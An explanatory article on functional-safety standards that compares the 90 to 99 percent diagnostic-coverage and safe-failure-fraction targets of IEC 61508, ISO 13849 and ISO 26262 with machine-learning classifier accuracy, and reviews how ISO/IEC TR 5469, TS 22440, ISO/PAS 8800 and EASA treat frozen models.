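# Can frozen machine-learning classifiers meet the 90 to 99 percent targets of functional safety?

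## What do the 90 and 99 percent targets in functional safety measure?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with control systems that people's safety depends on, such as the electronics that stop a press when a hand comes near or brake a train that has passed a red signal. IEC 61508 is the general international standard. Road vehicles have their own version, ISO 26262, and machine builders can choose between IEC 62061 and the older ISO 13849. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety as a state in which risk, meaning the frequency of harm combined with its severity, is below the level society tolerates. The standards apply this idea, rather than aiming for zero risk, by setting graded requirements for each protective function.

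Engineers now also build such functions with machine learning, for instance a camera whose software has learned to recognise a person. Developers usually give the quality of that software as a percentage, often between 90 and 99. The safety standards also contain figures of 90 and 99 percent, which are easy to confuse with these quality figures but have a narrow technical meaning.

### Safety functions and the ways they fail

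A safety function brings a system to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a hazard arises. *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the example of a circular saw behind a door. When someone opens the door, a switch detects it and a contactor (a heavy-duty relay) cuts power to the blade. Each opening of the door is a demand, an event that requires the function to act. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an industrial cell with a walking robot, where the demand occurs when a person breaks the beams of a light curtain. The robot must then come to a stable standstill and stay there until an operator resets the system.

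The later arithmetic depends on how often a safety function has to act. Under IEC 61508, a function is in low demand mode if it has to act no more than once a year, and in high demand mode if it has to act more often. A function that is part of normal running, such as a speed limiter, is in continuous mode.

The saw's contactor may weld shut after years of switching. This is a random hardware failure. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014), following ISO 26262, defines such a failure as one that can occur unpredictably during the lifetime of a hardware element and that follows a probability distribution. A manufacturer can't predict when a given contactor will weld, but with data on thousands of them it can state an average rate, usually in FIT (failures per billion hours). Good design does not bring this rate to zero, because all electronics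 eventually fail, as the chip maker Texas Instruments (2020) points out. The designer's remaining option is to detect the failure and limit its effect.

Systematic failures, by contrast, come from flaws such as a contactor too small for the motor or a program that ignores the door switch in one operating mode. A systematic failure always occurs when its triggering conditions are met. According to IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating method or the documentation removes its cause. Duplicate hardware may not help. IFA gives the example of an overvoltage in the power supply, which can disable two standard controllers working side by side at the same time.

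### The percentages: coverage of hardware failures

The 90 and 99 percent targets concern random hardware failures only. Engineers sort these failures by their effect. A safe failure leaves the function working or triggers it needlessly: a broken wire stops the saw, production halts and nobody gets hurt. A dangerous failure takes the function away. Automatic diagnostics catch some of the dangerous failures in time for the system to stop, while the others stay hidden until a demand or a manual inspection reveals them. With λS for the rate of safe failures, λDD for dangerous detected and λDU for dangerous undetected ones, the definitions are:

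**DC = λDD / (λDD + λDU)**

**SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)**

Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of the dangerous failure rate that diagnostics detect. The safe failure fraction (SFF) is the share of the total failure rate that is either safe or dangerous but detected. Because the SFF includes safe failures, it is higher than the DC of the same part, by an amount that depends on the ratio of safe to dangerous failures. Data sheets often do not separate the two, in which case IFA assumes, as a general approximation, that half of all failures are dangerous. On that assumption, a part with no diagnostics has an SFF of 50 percent, a DC of 80 percent gives an SFF of 90 percent, and an SFF of 99 percent requires a DC of 98 percent.

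ISO 13849 sorts diagnostic coverage (DC) into four bands. Coverage below 60 percent counts as none, 60 to below 90 percent as low, 90 to below 99 percent as medium, and 99 percent or more as high. The band helps determine the performance level (PL), a grade from a to e, with e the most reliable. Lundteigen's saw needs PL d because the blade can kill and operators must occasionally open the door to clear metal shavings. A single channel (one chain of switch, logic and contactor) with periodic testing reaches PL d only with medium coverage, so the target is 90 percent. Two redundant channels built from equally reliable parts reach PL d with 60 percent. PL e requires two channels and high coverage.

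For a chain of devices, the standard averages their DCs, weighting each by the device's dangerous failure rate. In the saw, the contactor fails dangerously ten times as often as the switch. If diagnostics covered 99 percent of the contactor's dangerous failures but only 60 percent of the switch's, the average would still be (10 × 99 + 1 × 60) / 11, or about 95 percent, because the switch has little weight in it.

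Designers usually take these figures from a table in the standard rather than from an experiment. As IFA explains, they list the tests that monitor each block and look up one of four typical DC values for each test. In the single-channel design with periodic testing, tests must normally run at least 100 times as often as demands arrive, unless the system tests itself at the moment of the demand and can still stop in time. For a door that opens once a day, the test must run about every 15 minutes.

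IEC 61508 uses the SFF to limit the safety integrity level (SIL) that engineers may claim for a piece of hardware, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, reproduces the limits. Those below apply to complex elements. An element is complex if engineers cannot fully determine its failure modes or its behaviour under fault, or if they lack dependable failure data for it. A processor running a classifier is a complex element, and smart sensors often are too.

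| Safe failure fraction | No redundancy | Tolerates one dangerous failure | Tolerates two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

A smart sensor with an SFF of 85 percent therefore cannot serve alone in a SIL 2 function. The designer has to add a second sensor or raise the SFF to 90 percent. For simple, well-understood components with the same SFF, the designer may claim up to one SIL higher. Where extensive field data exist, IEC 61508 also offers a route that does not use the SFF, but the designer must then attach a confidence level to the failure figures.

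The 90 to 99 percent range is a band of diagnostic coverage (DC) in ISO 13849 and of safe failure fraction (SFF) in IEC 61508. Lundteigen and Rausand read the SFF as the probability that a failure is safe, given that a failure has occurred. DC can similarly be read as the probability that a dangerous failure is detected, given that one has occurred. Neither figure is the share of demands on which the function works, so 90 percent DC does not mean that a door switch misses one opening in ten.

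Carmakers have a close relative of the SFF in the single-point fault metric (SPFM) of ISO 26262. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on software for managing safety evidence, gives the formula:

**SPFM = 1 − Σ(λSPF + λRF) / Σλ**

Both sums run over the safety-related hardware. λSPF is the rate of faults that can violate a safety goal on their own because no safety mechanism guards against them, and λRF is the rate of residual faults, which an existing mechanism fails to cover. *ACCESS* sets a target of 90 percent for its example. The metric is calculated from a list of components and their failure rates, and the software recalculates it whenever an engineer changes the underlying failure analysis.

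A companion figure, the latent-fault metric (LFM), deals with faults that do no harm alone and that nobody notices, such as a dead monitoring circuit, until a second fault arrives. ISO 26262 grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most severe, where ASIL stands for automotive safety integrity level. Texas Instruments lists the targets from ASIL B upward:

| Level | SPFM | LFM | Limit on dangerous failures per hour |
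|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | 100 FIT (10⁻⁷) |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | 100 FIT (10⁻⁷) |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | 10 FIT (10⁻⁸) |

### The absolute limits beside them

The last column of that table instead limits how often hardware failures may violate a safety goal per hour of operation, whatever share of them the diagnostics catch. Engineers divide this limit among the hardware components. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a ready-made control unit that uses 3 FIT and leaves the rest for the other hardware. For an ASIL D function, the rest would be 7 FIT. According to the chip maker Infineon, the hourly figure is one of two permitted methods, so a carmaker may show in another way that the residual risk is low enough.

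IEC 61508 has two absolute measures. It limits the probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) for low-demand functions, and the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) for high-demand and continuous functions. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), a paper about testing image classifiers, gives the upper limits. The last column adds the performance levels that Lundteigen matches to them.

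| Level | PFD below | PFH below | ISO 13849 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁵ | PL b and c |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | PL d |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | PL e |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | none |

Aviation goes further still. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* puts the target for each key aircraft component below 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour.

A component that fails dangerously once in a million hours on average has a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. A DC of 90 percent leaves a tenth of those failures undetected, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a DC of 99 percent leaves a hundredth, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the system has a single channel and every detected failure leads to a stop in time, the undetected rate is roughly the PFH. SIL 3 requires a PFH below 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the component just misses SIL 3 at 90 percent coverage and meets it at 99 percent, with a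 PFH a tenth of the limit.

For a low-demand function, the PFD is usually approximated as the undetected rate times half the interval between full manual tests. With one test a year, an interval of 8,760 hours, the PFD is about 4 × 10⁻⁴ at 90 percent coverage, or one failure in about 2,300 demands, and about 4 × 10⁻⁵ at 99 percent.

A second component that fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and has 99 percent coverage leaves 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour undetected, no better than the first component with 90 percent coverage. Because coverage is a ratio, a component with high coverage can still have a high rate of undetected dangerous failures. Lundteigen and Rausand similarly object that the SFF is a poor way to compare two products because it is a relative measure. For this reason, a percentage alone cannot satisfy the standards.

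An absolute rate alone does not satisfy them either, as the saw shows. From the makers' data on switching cycles, Lundteigen calculates a mean time to dangerous failure of 49,814 years for the switch and contactor together. That is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, far better than PL e requires, without any diagnostics. But ISO 13849, in the edition that IFA describes, caps the mean time used in the calculation at 100 years per channel (2,500 in the strictest architecture), so that reliable parts cannot make up for a poor structure or missing tests. A hundred years corresponds to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, almost exactly the rate of the component in the worked example, and diagnostics or a second channel must provide any further reduction.

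IEC 61508 limits the SIL by the SFF for the same reason. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that the limits keep designers from using over-optimistic PFD or PFH values to justify too simple an architecture. The lower SIL applies, so hardware whose PFH would suit SIL 3 but whose architecture allows only SIL 2 counts as SIL 2.

The two authors ask on what basis the committee fixed the relation between SFF and SIL, whether such prescriptive rules can give false comfort, and when a detected dangerous failure should count as safe. They still judge the constraints useful as a record of good practice. The question about detected failures matters because detection helps only if there is a safe state to go to, and Ding and colleagues' robot falls over when the system cuts its power.

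A system that meets both kinds of requirement can have a high DC and a very low PFH. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop with a DC of at least 99 percent. Its detection and evaluation stages together have a PFH of about 6 × 10⁻⁹, or about one dangerous failure per 19,000 years of continuous operation.

### Systematic failure: rigour without a rate

These calculations don't count software bugs. A PFH of 10⁻⁸ for a safety controller covers failures of its chips, contacts and connections. Slides by the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US transport department, state the orthodox view that software does not fail and has no failure rate, though the function it performs may be unsafe.

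For systematic failures, the standards require careful work, and more of it at higher levels. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, describe an ASIL as a degree of required rigour. They count 75 software development techniques in the standard, each with a grade of recommendation for each ASIL. For example, graceful degradation, in which a system keeps a reduced service after an error, is highly recommended for ASIL C and D, while independent parallel redundancy is highly recommended only for ASIL D. A developer complies by applying the techniques and documenting the result, and does not have to show that the program's hourly error rate is below a set limit. For machinery, IFA describes the corresponding analysis in ISO 13849 as "purely qualitative", with measures such as function testing, project management and monitoring of the program sequence.

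A good hardware figure cannot make up for weak software. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish hardware, systematic and software integrity and limit a product to the lowest of the three, so one with SIL 2 hardware and SIL 1 software can claim only SIL 1.

The orthodox view is slightly oversimplified, because bugs do cause failures with some frequency in use. That frequency depends on how often the triggering conditions arise, which depends on the surroundings as much as on the program, and no component data sheet lists it. Engineers can at least hope to find and remove a bug in conventional software, but Salay and colleagues note that a trained model typically keeps some error rate even on its test data, so designers must assume it will fail periodically.

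### What a frozen classifier is, and how developers score it

A classifier assigns each input to one of several categories, for example "person in the danger zone" or "zone empty". In supervised learning, the usual method, a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers mostly match the correct answers developers have supplied for many examples. A frozen model's parameters do not change after training, so it does not learn from the inputs it receives in service, and the same input always gives the same output.

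Safety engineers like this property. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, observes that safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system operates deterministically and that all its functions are safe. Freezing a model makes it deterministic but does not help prove that it is safe, because a frozen model that overlooks a crouching worker in one image will do so every time it processes that image. By the definitions above, this is a systematic failure, though it may not look like one on the factory floor, where light and camera noise make every frame slightly different and the model may detect a person in one frame and miss the same person in the next.

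To score a classifier, developers run it on examples that they kept out of training and count the right and wrong answers. The following numbers are invented, for a camera that watches a danger zone and a test with 10,000 images:

| | Classifier reports a person | Classifier reports an empty zone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person present | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Zone empty | 80 | 9,720 | 9,800 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here (180 + 9,720) / 10,000, or 99 percent. Recall is the share of cases needing a response that the classifier recognises, 180 of 200, or 90 percent. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 10 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which the classifier raises an alarm, 80 of 9,800, or about 0.8 percent.

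This classifier overlooks one person in ten but is still 99 percent accurate because most of the images are empty. A camera with its lens covered would report an empty zone every time and still be 98 percent accurate. Most classifiers compute a score and report a person only when it exceeds a threshold, so developers can usually trade misses against false alarms. Lowering the threshold catches more people but also stops the machine unnecessarily more often. For a safety function, the miss rate measures the dangerous errors. It is a share of demands, whereas diagnostic coverage is a share of hardware failures.

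## How do safety standards assess a model that has stopped learning?

The older safety standards demand enough rigour of software that a reviewer can trace each piece of code to a written requirement. But when a developer trains a network to recognise people on camera, nobody writes down the rule it uses to tell a crouching worker from a pallet.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. According to TR 5469, mature functional-safety standards did not deal with AI at the time, and some explicitly forbade it. To address this gap, the report classifies an AI application by its role in the safety system and by how far engineers can assess it with known methods. Frozen models can qualify for any role,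 while models that keep learning in service can qualify for only one. The report does not require either kind to reach a stated accuracy.

### Usage levels: what the AI does

The first axis has six usage levels.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | Offline only |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but makes no automatic decisions, for example in diagnostics | Offline only |
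| B1 | Helps only to develop the system; the resulting function can decide automatically | Offline only |
| B2 | Helps only to develop the system; the resulting function cannot decide automatically | Offline only |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Offline only |
| D | Is outside the safety function and, through segregation, cannot affect it | Online possible |

Offline learning takes place during development. A camera whose classifier stops a machine when it recognises a person is at level A1. A network that checks a laser scanner's signal for signs of a dirty lens would be at A2, provided it only reports what it finds. Level A2 matters here because functional safety's percentage targets mostly concern diagnostics. According to a note in TR 5469, the evaluation can change with how much safety depends on the diagnostic, which may be entirely or hardly at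 all.

At level C, the AI can change how often the safety function has to act. For instance, a classifier might slow a robot when someone walks towards it, so that people break the light curtain less often. Level D requires a barrier, such as a hypervisor (software that keeps programs on the same computer apart), so that the AI cannot affect the safety function.

The boundary between levels C and D is harder to draw in practice. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that forecasts how hydrogen will spread and shows the forecast to operators. A separate emergency shutdown, built on conventional safety logic, performs the safety function. The designers place their AI at level D and note that this level allows online updating, which can help in complex environments. But an operator acting on the forecast may prevent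 a shutdown, or cause one if the forecast is wrong. The AI therefore seems to change the demand rate, which is the technical report's own example of level C, where the model would have to be frozen. TR 5469 allows either classification, because it places aids for human supervisors at "Usage Level C or D".

### Technology classes: what engineers can show

The second axis has three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing functional-safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. Class III covers AI for which engineers cannot identify such requirements and methods.

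A single product may contain all three classes, because the classes apply to each technology element separately. A neural network runs on program libraries, a compiler translates it into machine code, and a processor executes that code. Engineers can review a C++ library under the software part of IEC 61508 like any other program, so it belongs to class I. The trained network is more likely to be class II or III. Designers analyse the processor's random failures as they would if it were running any other software.

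The two axes combine as follows:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards apply | Existing concepts plus an "appropriate set of requirements" | No adequate methods known in early 2024 |
| D | Existing standards apply | Existing standards apply | Existing standards apply |

The original table has a row for each level from A1 to C, but all five entries for class II are the same. According to a footnote, developers are to establish the requirements themselves, using the risk-reduction concepts of the existing standards and a literature review that takes up the later chapters. The table gives no SIL, accuracy or error rate, so a developer with a class II camera can learn from it that a route exists, but not how well the camera must perform.

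Whether a model falls into class II or class III also depends on the application and the state of research, because these determine whether methods exist to achieve the required safety properties. Developers select those properties case by case. The same kind of network might be class II in an evenly lit factory hall and class III on a foggy building site.

### What freezing changes in the classification

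In a trained model, most of the knowledge about the task is in the parameters. TR 5469 distinguishes three cases. In the first, engineers set the parameters by hand, which is often feasible for simple linear functions, and the model is class I. In the second, an algorithm derives the parameters from data, and engineers then analyse and verify the result and can also treat the model as class I. In the third, the parameters are too complex for anyone to understand, as is often the case with neural networks.

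A frozen classifier is therefore not necessarily in the difficult group. For example, a model might add two weighted sensor readings and stop the machine when the sum exceeds a limit. This is machine learning if an algorithm set the weights, but an engineer can still check the model's response over the whole input range on one sheet of paper. This advantage disappears quickly as models grow. Even decision trees, known for being easy to read, soon become too complex to follow in real applications.

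A model must be frozen to be admitted at levels A1 to C. The introduction to TR 5469 explains that continuous improvement moves a function away from the behaviour that engineers have rigorously tested. In a later passage, which is milder than the table's footnote, TR 5469 calls only for very careful consideration before anyone uses a self-adapting system at these levels.

However, freezing a model does not move it from class III to class II, because the main obstacles to verifying a trained network already exist when training ends. The first is that the network has training images instead of a specification, so an engineer cannot trace a particular behaviour back to a particular statement of what the network should do.

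Engineers also cannot separate one protective measure from another inside the network. In a conventional program, they address each identified hazard with one or more measures, which they design not to interfere with each other and can test one at a time. If they add images of crouching workers to a network's training set, the new images may also change how the network responds to people on ladders. Freezing the model prevents further interference after the last training run, but the team must still find out what that run changed.

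Finally, the usual measures of test coverage work poorly for most models derived from data. Testers of ordinary software design some tests from the problem description and others from the structure of the code, and the two correspond to some degree. Most models derived from data lack this correspondence, so running every line of the program is little evidence that the tests cover every relevant kind of scene.

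TR 5469 also notes that a deterministic model can seem probabilistic because its operating environment varies so much. Engineers already make probabilistic assumptions about hardware failures and about software with a long service record, and one response is to extend these assumptions to the environment. TR 5469 describes this approach as relevant to AI but relatively novel. It would be the obvious way to give a classifier a failure rate, but it is far less established than the hardware calculations whose results that rate would have to match.

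### From desirable properties to acceptance criteria

The technical report proposes a three-stage realisation principle for models that existing standards do not fully cover. The stages are data acquisition, knowledge induction (which includes training) from data and human expertise, and processing to produce outputs. A frozen model finishes the second stage before deployment, then keeps receiving new images and runs the third stage on each one.

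For each stage, developers first name desirable properties. They then break these down into topics, choose detailed methods for each topic, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. An invented example for a camera that watches a danger zone shows the steps:

| Stage | Desirable property | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | Images represent the workplace | Check the collection against a list of postures, clothing and lighting | A minimum number of images for each combination |
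| Knowledge induction | Small disturbances do not change the answer | Train and test with added camera noise | A maximum loss of recall at a given noise level |
| Processing | The system recognises doubtful cases | Estimate the uncertainty of each answer | A limit above which the machine stops |

Developers identify and confirm the criteria during development. The criteria may include metrics and thresholds, such as limits on estimated uncertainty, but the technical report does not set their values. Developers have to include the criteria in an overall acceptance argument, for instance in an assurance case, a structured document that links safety claims to evidence.

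The argument must also be consistent with a general principle for accepting risk. TR 5469 lists several that long predate machine learning. Under ALARP, the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable. GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", compares a new system with the one it replaces. MEM limits how much a new technology may add to minimum endogenous mortality, the lowest natural death rate in the population.

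These principles can lead to different figures for the same classifier. Under GAMAB, a camera that replaces a light curtain has to protect people at least as well as the curtain did. Under ALARP, the developer has to show that the cost of further improvement would be out of proportion to the benefit. A classifier with 99 percent recall might pass one test and fail the other, and its recall alone doesn't determine the result of either.

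### Ladkin's criticism of the architecture

The system safety specialist Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, doubts that the technical report describes AI systems generally enough. He quotes a passage that divides AI into a model, which holds the knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses that knowledge for tasks such as prediction. He compares the model to an oracle and the algorithm to conventional software that queries it. Some theorem provers work like this.

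Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive flight control, which NASA tested on a modified F-15 fighter in the early 2000s. A neural network helped steer the aircraft normally even when some control surfaces were unavailable. Such a controller receives a fixed set of information about the aircraft and its environment and issues commands to the control surfaces and engines. It does not query a model or issue predictions. In the passage Ladkin quotes, the algorithm has no safety role of its own, and engineers can often handle it with IEC 61508. In the aircraft, the corresponding component contains the neural network, and a wrong command from it can cause harm directly. He concludes that publishing the technical report will not adequately settle the safety of adaptive controllers.

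Ladkin's criticism applies less well to the published edition, which divides AI into a model and its parameters and places the knowledge in the parameters. A neural controller fits that description more easily. The published edition also defines "AI model", a term Ladkin found undefined. His wider point about adaptive control still holds, because a controller that adapts in flight learns online, and the classification table therefore excludes it from levels A1 to C. A frozen image classifier is a much easier case because it receives an image and returns a category, which fits either version of the architecture.

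When another program queries a model, Ladkin thinks it is enough to know which queries arise and whether one can argue that the model answers them accurately. This is more useful than an average test score because the queries in a factory may differ from those in the test set. He leaves open how to express this accuracy in terms of risk, which he calls "the big question".

Ladkin also points out that the technical report contains no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot comply with it as it can with IEC 61508. But he adds that courts and other outside organisations treat even non-binding IEC documents as evidence of what the profession considers good practice. A manufacturer that ignored the classification might have to explain why after an accident.

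### TS 22440 and the next edition of IEC 61508

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in three parts, is to provide binding requirements. Part 1 contains requirements and Part 2 gives guidance, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry of the German standards body DIN. Both parts cover the properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures of AI in safety functions, and developers are to use them with the applicable functional-safety standards. Part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples of application. According to the British standards body BSI, the series applies to all AI technologies and covers machine learning in detail.

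None of the three parts of ISO/IEC TS 22440 appears to be final. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and the hydrogen dispersion paper still describes the specification as under development in October 2026. The abstracts of the first two parts mention no numerical target for a trained model. The stated subject matter suggests that the specification will set out what developers must demonstrate and by which methods, but let them choose the target.

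The specification is still a draft, but it matters because the next edition of IEC 61508 relies on it. The current edition, the second, dates from 2010. The IEC put the third edition's definitions to a vote from February to May 2025 (IEC, 2025) and registered the final draft of Part 2, on hardware and systems, on 29 May 2026. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

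BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* sets out the draft scope of Part 1, which adopts the technology classes under the name "software technology class". The standard applies directly to class I software, and to class II software in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440. The scope makes no such provision for class III. If the new edition appears before TS 22440 is finished, the developer of a class II classifier will have the standard without the additional requirements.

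A note in the same scope allows engineers to apply a SIL to the hardware that executes software of class I, II or III. This matters when comparing percentages, because a chip maker could show that a processor meets the hardware limits of SIL 3 while the network running on it has no SIL.

Under another note, suppliers who sell only part of a safety function can apply the standard to their part, but it "does not provide a final SIL statement" for that part alone. A buyer of an AI camera or chip with a safety certificate therefore has to check whether the assessors examined the processor, the development process, the trained model or the complete function from camera to brake. Only an assessment of the complete function supports a claim about the protection people get.

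The third edition still grades software techniques and measures by the required systematic capability, according to BSI's draft scope for Part 3. Systematic capability is the degree of confidence that an element is protected against systematic failure. IEC's list of changes includes clearer requirements for formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Such proofs can help with the code around a network, but proofs about the network itself again need a precise statement of what a person looks like to a camera.

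### Road vehicles: ISO/PAS 8800

Carmakers can already consult ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It addresses three sources of undesired vehicle behaviour: random hardware errors, systematic errors and what ISO calls output insufficiencies. An example of the last is a frozen classifier that runs exactly as built but fails to recognise a pedestrian in dark clothing. This is still a systematic failure, but the separate name signals that no faulty line of code caused it.

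ISO/PAS 8800 works together with two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, as *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, which matter especially where a function depends on complex sensors such as cameras and radar. Engineers break down the safety requirements for the vehicle function in the usual way and allocate some of them to the AI system. Under ISO/PAS 8800, they also turn these into AI safety requirements, and if the AI system cannot meet them, they feed that result back into the design of the whole vehicle function.

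A required accuracy could arise from that last step. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended inputs, including the functional requirements, the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, a definition of the input space, safety analyses and insufficiencies discovered during operation. Its example is a module that detects whether an automated vehicle is inside the area it was designed for. The module's requirements come from an analysis of what could happen if it were wrong, so they could differ for another vehicle or area.

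ISO's document has one section on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and another on metrics, measurements and threshold design. The second is in the chapter on deriving requirements, so developers are probably meant to work out thresholds for each function rather than look them up. ISO presents the document's safety-related properties as material for "a convincing safety assurance claim". A universal minimum recall would not fit this approach well, because the same classifier might control an emergency brake in one car and a warning light in another.

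ISO 26262 sets the target for the hardware's single-point fault metric. It doesn't set the required recall of the network on that hardware, so the developer must determine that figure through their own analysis and defend it in the safety argument.

A full standard is at the first stage of development. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects, one for general requirements (*Road Vehicles — AI Safety*) and one for definitions and concepts. The general requirements are to be independent of any particular AI technology, and later parts are to refine them for specific methods such as machine learning. A figure for one kind of model would fit better in those later parts, if the committee wanted one at all.

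### Aviation and the EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also starts with frozen models. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that learn offline and excludes those that continue to learn in service. EASA asks applicants to define performance metrics for their model as part of the safety assessment. ARP6983/ED-324, a joint project of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, also focuses on offline learning. As in the other sectors, a frozen model is easier to bring into the approval process, but the applicant still has to connect its error rate to the safety target for the aircraft function.

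EU machinery law makes a similar distinction, but less precisely. The 2023 Machinery Regulation requires an independent conformity assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It does not define "self-evolving behaviour", which lawyers and manufacturers can read in two ways.

On the narrow reading, a frozen classifier falls outside the category because its behaviour does not evolve in use. This is the more natural reading, and it matches the technical standards' distinction between offline and online learning. On the broad reading, the classifier falls inside the category because its behaviour evolved during training without a programmer specifying it, which is the reason for requiring an outside check. The rule's purpose gives this reading some support, since a frozen network is still opaque and still depends on its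 training data.

The choice of reading matters commercially because almost all classifiers in safety functions are frozen, and the narrow reading would exclude them from this category. The choice would not affect how accurate they need to be. Under either reading, the manufacturer has to show that the machine is safe. The dispute is about whether an independent body must check the evidence.

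## Can a classifier's accuracy count as diagnostic coverage?

If a classifier looks for faults in other safety equipment, a developer can calculate a diagnostic coverage (DC) from its recall, though the result may differ a lot from the test score. If the classifier performs the safety function itself, such as recognising people in a danger zone with a camera, its recall is not a DC, even if it reaches 99 percent. The chip that runs the model also has a DC, which is unrelated to how well the model classifies.

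### When the classifier performs the safety function

A person who walks into the danger zone places a demand on the safety function, even though nothing in the safety system has failed. Recall measures how often the classifier detects such a person, whereas DC measures how much of the dangerous hardware failure rate the diagnostics detect. If the classifier misses the person, the safety function itself has failed, but the self-tests find no fault because every component is working as built. The machine keeps running unless a separate monitor catches the error.

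The two percentages therefore lead to very different failure rates. The comparison below assumes a part that fails dangerously once in a million hours and a classifier that faces one demand an hour.

| | Part with 99% DC | Classifier with 99% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Dangerous hardware failure | Person enters the danger zone |
| Frequency of the event | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 1 per hour |
| Share that goes undetected | 1% | 1% |
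| Dangerous failures left | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 10⁻² per hour |
| Average time between them | about 11,400 years | 100 hours |

The classifier's figure is a million times worse, entirely because people enter the zone a million times as often as the part fails. SIL 1, the lowest level, requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and the classifier's rate is a thousand times that limit.

Most of these misses would not injure anyone, since the person may notice the machine and step back. That does not improve the figure, because the risk analysis behind a SIL normally already accounts for the possibility of avoiding harm. But it does matter that the 99 percent refers to people rather than images, because a camera that takes many pictures of each visitor has many chances to recognise them. However, a model that overlooks someone in one picture is likely to overlook them in the next.

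The closest match in the safety standards to a classifier's miss rate is the probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD). A developer comparing a classifier with a safety target should start with PFD and not use the diagnostic coverage (DC) table.

Recall is at least relevant, but overall accuracy is less useful, as the invented camera with 99 percent accuracy and a 10 percent miss rate showed. According to TR 5469, developers use accuracy to manage training, and higher accuracy suggests a better model, but it is "not generally enough" to ensure the required safety properties. One reason is that any single metric discards information and can hide a safety problem. The report recommends further metrics, for instance for misclassifications that affect safety. It also calls for test data that include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis, in all its reasonable variations,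 and for answers that remain stable when the input varies in ways a human would consider irrelevant.

### When the classifier diagnoses other equipment

A trained model can also monitor safety equipment. Suppose a chemical plant has an emergency shut-off valve, and a classifier analyses its movement and sound during short test strokes. The valve is part of the safety function, so its inability to close is a dangerous hardware failure, and detecting that failure counts towards DC. TR 5469 places this diagnostic use at level A2.

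A classifier's accuracy can count as diagnostic coverage only if the equipment it monitors belongs to the safety function. If the same classifier monitored the sound of a pump that might burst, the pump's failure would be a demand on the plant's shutdown system. Missing the pump fault would then be a failure on demand, as with the camera.

The current edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence in roughly this role, in a passage quoted by Braband and Schäbe (2020) in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*. It describes AI as supporting the forecasting and correction of faults, maintenance and supervision, but the standard marks AI for fault correction as not recommended from SIL 2 upward. Braband and Schäbe link this to the standard's objection to systems that reconfigure themselves after a fault and so become unpredictable. On that reading, the objection hardly applies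 to a frozen classifier that only reports a fault and leaves the reaction to fixed logic.

To obtain the coverage, the developer needs the recall for each type of fault and has to weight it by how often that fault occurs:

**DC = Σ(λᵢ × rᵢ) / Σλᵢ**

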